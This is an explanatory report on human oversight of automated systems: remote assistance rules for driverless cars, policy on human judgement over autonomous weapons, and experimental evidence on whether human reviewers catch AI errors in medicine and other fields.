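California adopted its regulations on 28 April 2026, and the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. Remote assistants must have a valid driving licence and be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and keep it there. The company must train and certify them for each type of request they answer. Remote drivers need a state permit, three years with a licence and a good driving record. These stricter conditions make sense because a remote driver's mistake can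 directly affect how the car moves.

The Department of Motor Vehicles accepts foreign licences, so Waymo can continue to use agents in the Philippines. Companies must explain how they choose the number of agents on duty, but the regulations set no minimum.

Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call during the power cut shows why a hotline needs a time limit. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and the company must have staff who can immobilise it, move it as directed or let an official move it. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. These requirements come from a 2024 law passed after San Francisco's emergency services complained about stalled robotaxis.

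The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not to questions from cars, so another backlog of questions at dark traffic lights would not in itself break the limit. Most of the resulting stops would also not appear in the new reports on *immobilisations*, which the regulations define as stops in a traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it. More than 96% of the long stops in San Francisco ended without either. The Public Utilities Commission separately counts stops of two minutes or more, including those where nobody has to retrieve or drive the car.

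Police can now issue a *notice of noncompliance* to the company if its car breaks a traffic law, since there is no driver to fine. The company must pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a danger of injury. The legislators' briefing identifies two weaknesses: a notice carries no set penalty, and police do not have to send the department a copy, so the department relies on companies to report their own violations.

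However, the department can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area or hours. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet.

**SB 1246**, a bill by the Californian state senator Dave Cortese, went further. The June 2026 version required at least one remote worker for every five driverless passenger vehicles, and required remote staff to be in the United States and hold Californian licences. Applied to Waymo's whole fleet of 3,000, that ratio would have required 600 people on duty instead of 70. The bill's sponsor, the trade union SEIU, cited the power cut as evidence that existing rules were inadequate. The industry's trade association wanted legislators to see how the 30-second rule worked before fixing a ratio. The Assembly committee doubted that technicians could meet fixed arrival times in heavy traffic,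 and warned that requiring Californian licences would exclude Americans in other states.

The bill became law on 30 September 2026, according to *SB 1246* (2026) on the legislation tracker GovBuddy. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the office of Senator Dave Cortese, describes a requirement for *remote drivers* to be in the United States and hold an American licence. If the law uses that term as the regulations do, the requirement would not cover Waymo's assistants in the Philippines. The June version also required the department to set maximum arrival times for technicians by January 2028. A CalMatters digest describes a milder duty to adopt guidelines on reasonable times by July 2028.

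A 2021 German law allows cars without a driver in approved areas if a *technical supervisor* is available. The supervisor must be able to switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes, but does not have to watch it continuously. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid white line, the car must stop safely, propose crossing the line and send the supervisor enough information to judge the proposal. The car may cross only if the supervisor approves, and even then it must not cross if doing so would endanger someone.

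German legislators adopted this rule because traffic law sometimes has to give way to common sense, and they wanted a person to make that judgement. The drawback is that the car has to wait for the decision. If one event blocked many cars at once, a German fleet could face a backlog like Waymo's.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes between cars with and without a *user-in-charge*, a person in the car who must be ready to take over if the car signals them to. If there is no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the trip, including detecting and responding to problems. The Act does not require the operator to approve individual manoeuvres, and it leaves details such as staffing to later regulations. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

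In January 2026 a UN working group completed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, for a vote by the wider forum in June. UN Regulation No. 157 specifies how long a driver has to respond, but the draft cannot set such a limit for cars without a driver. It focuses on the manufacturer, who must present evidence that the system is safe, manage its risks and monitor its performance on the road.

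## Weapons: human judgement over the use of force

American policy on weapons requires that commanders be able to exercise judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Rules for driverless cars are similar. They mostly require a person to be available, and rarely require that person to approve a manoeuvre.

### Software that proposes targets and weapons that select them

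Armed forces can use AI at two points in an attack. Targeting software sorts through satellite images, intercepted calls and other intelligence, and proposes places or people to attack. If an officer must approve a proposal before anyone fires, this is review before action.

An autonomous weapon selects its target after someone has launched it or switched it on. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and destroys the ones it finds. The person who launches it decides where and when it searches but does not approve the particular radar it hits.

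The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies American weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Depends on the weapon | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon | Watch, and stop an attack | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles |
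| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | Nothing | A drone that hunts for radars |

The same machine can belong in different categories depending on how an army uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which would make them semi-autonomous in practice. A later user could drop that step.

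A semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" that a person has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander still selected the targets.

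### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible because the right level differs between weapons and kinds of warfare.

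The Congressional Research Service also explains that human judgement covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander could therefore comply with the policy by sending a radar-hunting drone to an area where all the radars belong to the enemy, without approving the strike itself. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal ones.

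Much of the judgement therefore comes before the attack, and the directive regulates the preparation in some detail:

- The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
- The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it.
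- Lawyers must check that the weapon complies with the laws of war.

Many autonomous weapons also need *senior review*. Three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must do so before troops can use it. The department's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials approve a type of weapon, so senior review does not provide human review of any particular attack.

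Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles are also exempt if they fire at objects, not people. For bases and crewed ships or vehicles, the exemption covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise. This is sensible because an officer has no time to approve each shot when a missile is seconds away.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now receives notice of any waiver and an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, but the public learns much less. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

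### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the update should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, but does not prescribe new wording on human judgement. No revised text appears to have been published by December 2026, so the January 2023 version is the latest public one.

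US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon can make such changes without a vote in Congress and only has to notify Congress within 30 days.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would write the "appropriate levels" rule into statute, which would make it harder to change. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would check performance.

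According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took action against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, in early 2026 after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A California federal court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

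### Why the laws of war call for human judgement

The main rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its basic principles as binding custom. Three of these principles require judgements that are hard to automate:

- Distinction. Attackers may target fighters and military objects, but not civilians or civilian buildings. Recognising a rifle is not enough, because a farmer may carry one, and a soldier who is surrendering is protected.
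- Proportionality. Even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal an hour before enemy troops cross it and very little a week later.
- Precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian, which is difficult if nobody can contact the weapon after launch.

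The treaty requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. Keeping a commander in charge also means someone can be held responsible for an unlawful attack, since a court cannot try a machine.

None of these rules expressly requires a person to approve each strike. A commander can judge the risk to civilians in advance if the weapon will search an empty stretch of sea for an hour. In a city, people may enter a building between the launch and the strike, so an earlier judgement soon goes out of date. The American government also argues that automation can help forces comply with these rules. According to a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians.

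### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. They broadly take three positions:

1. A binding treaty. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch want one that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. About 30 countries have called for a ban in advance.
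2. National policies and voluntary commitments. The United States does not support a ban. It issued a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024.
3. Existing law. Russia, among others, argues that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that no new treaty is needed.

A treaty would be harder to abandon than a national policy, which a government can rewrite in a few months. But compliance would be hard to verify. If only settings and procedures require an operator's consent before an Altius drone attacks, an inspector might not be able to tell by examining the drone whether its owner was obeying the treaty.

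WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70 during a week of talks in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. Delegates still disagreed about how to describe the human role. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records one delegation's demand to prohibit systems that do not allow meaningful human control or context-appropriate human judgement and control.

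The expert group that ran the talks adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair (United Nations, 2026). The text under discussion was non-binding (Le Poidevin, 2026), so adopting the report did not oblige any army to change its practice. Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, hoped the convention's review conference, scheduled for November, would take the work forward. Because members decide by consensus, a single government could block negotiations there.

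### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

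Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public therefore does not know who approved the target, how long they spent on it, what the software showed them or why the warnings had no effect. Palantir's denial and the reports of outdated intelligence could both be true. If a military database still listed the school as a military site, software working as designed could propose it as a target.

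A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but an officer may have had longer to consider the school, because several teams can work at once and planners may choose targets long before a war starts. More time would not necessarily have helped, since an officer could spend an hour reading an outdated record and still approve the strike. A recent photograph of the playground might reveal the mistake in seconds.

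Directive 3000.09 probably does little about this kind of failure. It covers only weapon systems, which seems to leave out separate software that only proposes targets. If a person then selects the target, the missile counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would leave the same gap. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

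### Whether a human approver protects civilians

The case for human approval is that people can interpret a scene in ways that software may not. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, gives the example of a child crouching beside a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians.

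Ramos's own experience only partly supports his view. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision was his, so the case shows the value of having someone answerable, but not that people identify targets more accurately than machines. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped.

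An approver may add even less when software proposes targets faster than people can check them. Suppose targeting software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and 50 of them are civilian. Ten officers working 12-hour shifts have about seven minutes for each proposal. If a proper check with recent images takes half an hour, they can check only 240. If they choose those at random and never make a mistake, they will find about 12 of the 50 civilian targets. If they approve the rest unchecked, they will approve about 38 civilian targets.

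In a 2024 report by the Israeli magazine +972, intelligence officers said that during the war in Gaza they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. They did this even though they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man wrongly marked because of his name or phone. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts must examine each target independently.

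Approvers can also fail when they have only one case to consider. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence system in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they shot down the jet, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Automation bias, which experiments have measured in other fields, may make such mistakes more likely.

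Militaries can often give reviewers more time, though. A Patriot crew cannot postpone its response to an incoming missile, but a strike on a building can usually wait a day. In the example above, the officers could hold the 760 unchecked proposals and first review those near homes or based on old intelligence. The risk of waiting is that the enemy may move weapons out of the building or use them before the strike. The laws of war require attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, but they set no limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour.

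An army could measure whether its approvers make a difference by recording how often they reject a proposal, and by adding known civilian sites to exercises and counting how many they catch. The Senate committee's draft would require some of the necessary records for the systems it covers, including a database of failures and near misses.

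## How often reviewers catch the machine's errors

The number of proposals an officer rejects shows how often the officer disagreed with the software, but not how often the officer was right. To measure that, researchers give people cases with known answers and compare the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone, and the person after seeing the machine's output.

The relevant comparison depends on the choice an organisation faces. An American clinic must have a physician interpret every mammogram, so it needs to know whether physicians do better with the software than without it. A bank whose software could close alerts on its own needs to know whether adding an analyst improves the results. The experiments mostly show that people do better with software than without it, but that adding a person does not improve on the software alone.

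### Early experiments

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how far radiologists follow a machine that is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, although the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

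| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, with more than 15 years of experience on average, miscategorised more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly.

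The effect could be larger or smaller in a hospital. No patient's care depended on the answers, which may have made readers more willing to accept the suggestions. But 30% of the suggestions in the second set were wrong, so these readers had more reason to doubt them than users of a product that is nearly always right. A wrong category doesn't always harm the patient, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

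For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI lacked, such as the patient's history. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own judgement. To see why the second mistake matters, suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 70%, and the software also gives 70%. If the two estimates were independent, together they would raise the chance to about 84%. But if both are based on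 the same shadow, the chance is still about 70%.

The results of the two experiments are compatible, because a reader who cannot tell good advice from bad will accept some wrong suggestions and reject some right ones. Teaching that reader to trust the machine less would lead them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more right ones.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing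 the AI's output, so this is mostly evidence about review before action.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the machine, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the machine was better, adding a person made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers had shown both effects with the same experimental design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

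Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. This would make human review less effective as machines improve, because more of the remaining errors will be on tasks where the reviewer is weaker than the machine.

### Experiments with newer models

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Their October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

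The second figure is worse than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is not evidence of a decline. It also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work by hand on just 30 papers at each stage. Peer review takes time, so many of the papers tested models that companies have since replaced.

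Some newer experiments measure what people do with an AI's output as well as whether they agree with it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists assessed breast images alongside risk estimates from a language model. Wrong estimates had no statistically clear effect on the BI-RADS categories the trainees chose, but they made the trainees' care recommendations significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases where a trainee chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, the trainee still changed the recommended care to match the estimate, which an audit of the categories alone would miss.

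Experienced reviewers are sometimes less swayed by the machine's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of ratings, down from 63.3% without the AI. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each group gave only 30 of these ratings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune. Some of the false marks were on harmless variations in the arteries, which an expert may recognise at sight.

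### A weaker reviewer for a stronger system

In Microsoft's latest diagnosis study, an AI system called MAI-DxO did much better than a group of generalist doctors, which raises the question of what a doctor can add to it. MAI-DxO uses several AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to imitate a panel of physicians. The system and the doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions, ordering tests and then giving a diagnosis.

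*Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the tool was right on 83.2% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right on 36.1% with reference materials and 22% without them. On cases from an emergency department, the tool scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%.

Suppose a doctor from the 36.1% group reviewed the system's diagnoses on the hard cases. If the two made their mistakes independently, 100 cases would divide roughly like this:

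| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 30 | 53 |
| **System wrong** | 6 | 11 |

When the doctor and the system disagree and one of them is right, it is the system nine times out of ten. A doctor who always insisted on their own diagnosis would cut accuracy from 83% to 36%, a loss of 47 points. Even perfect judgement about when to intervene would raise it by only six points, to 89%, because the doctor alone is right in just six cases per hundred.

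This calculation may underestimate reviewers, because checking a diagnosis is often easier than finding it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can still notice that the patient lacks its main symptom. The doctors were also generalists working on cases they would normally refer to specialists. The published figures compare doctors and the system working separately, so they don't show how well the two could work together. The researchers will next test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in a Boston hospital's emergency waiting room, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

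Information that the machine lacks helps a weaker reviewer most. Context helped the radiologists in the X-ray experiment, even though the AI's predictions did not. A doctor in the room might notice that a patient is confused, or learn that he stopped taking his tablets a week ago. A reviewer who sees only the file the machine was given doesn't have this advantage.

Doctors might also be better at considering alternative diagnoses. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 standard cases. Given complete information, the models found the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But according to Medical Economics, they failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

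In contrast, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, and suggests using such models for second opinions early in care, when information is limited. The two studies may have marked the lists differently, since including the right answer is easier than producing a complete list. Basing a review process on this supposed human advantage would be unwise without testing it on the model in use.

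### When review adds errors

A reviewer can change a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose a machine handles 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. Reviewers correct half of its errors but wrongly overturn 1% of its correct outputs. They fix 100 of the 200 errors and create 98 new ones among the 9,800 correct outputs, so reviewing all 10,000 cases reduces the total from 200 errors to 198.

The same reviewers would do a lot of good with a worse machine and harm with a better one:

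| Machine's error rate | Errors without review | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 98 | 198 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |

In general, if the machine is wrong in a share *q* of cases, and reviewers correct a share *h* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *w* of its correct outputs, review reduces the number of errors only when

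*qh* > (1 − *q*)*w*, that is, when *h*/*w* > (1 − *q*)/*q*.

For review to prevent more errors than it introduces, reviewers must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one when the software's error rate is 2%, and more than 99 times as likely when it is 1%. If a supplier halves its software's error rate, a useful review step can therefore become harmful unless the reviewers also become more reluctant to overrule the software.

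This calculation counts all errors equally. If the 100 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 98 new ones were unnecessary recalls, most hospitals would consider the review worthwhile. If a bank's analysts released 100 legitimate payments and 98 fraudulent ones, the bank would probably be worse off.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias changes how people interpret the evidence. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment saw the same scans both times, but a false mark made many of them suspect a bulge. People can also dismiss advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. This makes them less likely to accept the machine's errors but more likely to overturn its correct outputs.

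People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group suggested that people become quicker to answer "nothing there" when tools are rare, rather than worse at seeing them. Radiologists react similarly. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read a set of mammograms with an unusually high share of cancers found more of them than the original screeners had, but also raised more false alarms.

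The last row of the table above is therefore probably too optimistic, because it assumes reviewers still catch half the errors when only one output in 100 is wrong.

*Shared blind spots* affect even alert reviewers. If software and a radiologist each miss 10% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If both miss the same faint tumours, together they could miss as many as 10%. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that people and AI will catch each other's errors.

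Time pressure leaves reviewers with little choice but to agree with the machine. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 students' answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The reviews alleged in the Cigna suit lasted 1.2 seconds. Reviewers may also speed up without being rushed. According to RSNA, average reading times in the mammography experiment fell as the session went on, which could reflect growing trust in the AI or growing familiarity with the task.

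*Loss of skill* takes longer. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

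The study cannot show that AI makes doctors worse at their jobs, although many people took it as proof. It compared different patients at different times, and doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI or work without it. In colonoscopies with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier 28.4%. Unless the AI was making doctors worse even while they used it, something else had probably changed, such as the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so part of the decline could have come from doctors paying less attention when the usual prompts were missing.

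Still, the concern is reasonable, because a reviewer must be able to do the task well enough to notice a mistake, and people generally learn and maintain that ability through practice. Trainees who have always had the software's answer may never develop it.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued that findings like these undermine the laws that rely on human review. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier to adopt systems that would otherwise be too inaccurate or too controversial.

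If critics object to software that tells social workers which families to investigate, the agency can reply that the software only advises and a social worker decides. The agency can then avoid showing that the software is good enough to use, even if social workers almost always follow it. Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan.

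The main reply is that review can succeed if it is well designed. Gaube and colleagues accept that poor arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They distinguish three goals for oversight, from easiest to hardest. The first is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the machine fails or reaches its limits. The second is detecting and correcting errors. The third is *synergy*, in which the person and the machine together do better than either alone.

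The negative averages found by Vaccaro and colleagues measure synergy, and a review step can be worthwhile without it. For example, a clinician who takes over when the software cannot read a blurred image is useful even if they add nothing on clear images. The MASAI trial of breast screening also suggests that well-placed readers with AI can do better than readers without it.

The reply answers Green's first objection well but the second only partly. A successful trial in Swedish breast screening is not evidence that an untested review step in a benefits office works, yet the agency can cite its reviewers whether or not they catch errors. The EU's AI Act does not currently remove this problem, because Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee but does not require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch.

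### Which remedies work

Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define what an effective reviewer needs. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions, which Faas and colleagues summarise:

- *Causal power*: the means to intervene and reduce the risk.
- *Epistemic access*: enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do about it.
- *Self-control*: command of their own actions, so that they are not exhausted or drunk, for example.
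- *Fitting intentions*: the motivation to do the job properly.

The list helps identify gaps in the law. The AI Act covers the first two conditions but does not directly address fatigue or employers who pay reviewers to agree with the machine. However, the list cannot establish in advance that a review will work. The experts in the mammography experiment were qualified and free to reject every suggestion, yet they misjudged most of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

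Reviewers can't simply adopt the machine's answer if they record their own before seeing it. PRAIM's "safety net" alert used a version of this approach. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether or not the AI was right. Judging first may therefore create more errors than it fixes. In the example with an error rate of 2%, suppose it raised the share of errors that reviewers catch from 50% to 60%, and the share of correct outputs they overturn from 1% to 1.5%. They would then fix 120 errors and create 147. Judging first also takes as long as doing the whole task without the machine.

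The evidence for **explanations and confidence scores** is mixed. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, although the experiments that offered them may have differed in other ways. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, tested explanations and attempts to make radiologists more or less trusting of AI. In every version, the radiologists tended to follow the AI's suggestions, whether they were right or wrong.

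**Giving reviewers fewer and harder cases** has better support. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not prove cause and effect. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude, in the August 2026 version of their paper, that unless radiologists can learn to use AI predictions properly, it is best to give most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person assisted by the AI.

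The override example shows why. Suppose the software can pick out 1,000 of the 10,000 cases that contain 150 of its 200 errors. If reviewers check only those, they fix 75 errors and create about nine, which leaves 134 errors instead of 198, for a tenth of the work. Even if these cases are difficult and reviewers wrongly overturn 5% of the correct outputs, only about 168 errors remain. Reviewers don't see the 50 errors outside the selection, so the organisation still needs random checks.

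An organisation can measure how often reviewers catch the machine's errors by planting known ones among the cases they review, as long as it removes the planted errors before anyone acts on them. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If reviewers catch 50 out of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The result depends on which errors are planted, because reviewers may catch obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones.

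Planted errors may also keep people alert. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep searching properly when targets became rare again. But if vigilance falls mainly because people become quicker to answer "nothing there", practice that reverses this will also produce more false alarms. The organisation should therefore also plant difficult but correct outputs and count how many reviewers overturn.

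Many organisations already record the override rate, which is how often reviewers change the machine's output. A rate near zero suggests rubber-stamping, unless the machine is nearly perfect. A higher rate is easy to misread. In the first override example, reviewers change 198 of 10,000 outputs, or 1.98%. They miss half of the machine's errors, and almost half of their changes are mistakes, but a manager who knew that the machine was wrong 2% of the time might conclude that they were catching almost every error.

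To tell the difference, someone has to establish the right answer for samples of both the outputs that reviewers changed and those they left alone. Having people judge some cases without the software also helps, because it gives them practice and shows how good they are unaided. Where the law allows software to act alone, an organisation can also leave a random share of low-risk cases unreviewed. If those cases turn out no worse than the reviewed ones, it has good reason to move its reviewers elsewhere.

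## Who is held responsible when review fails

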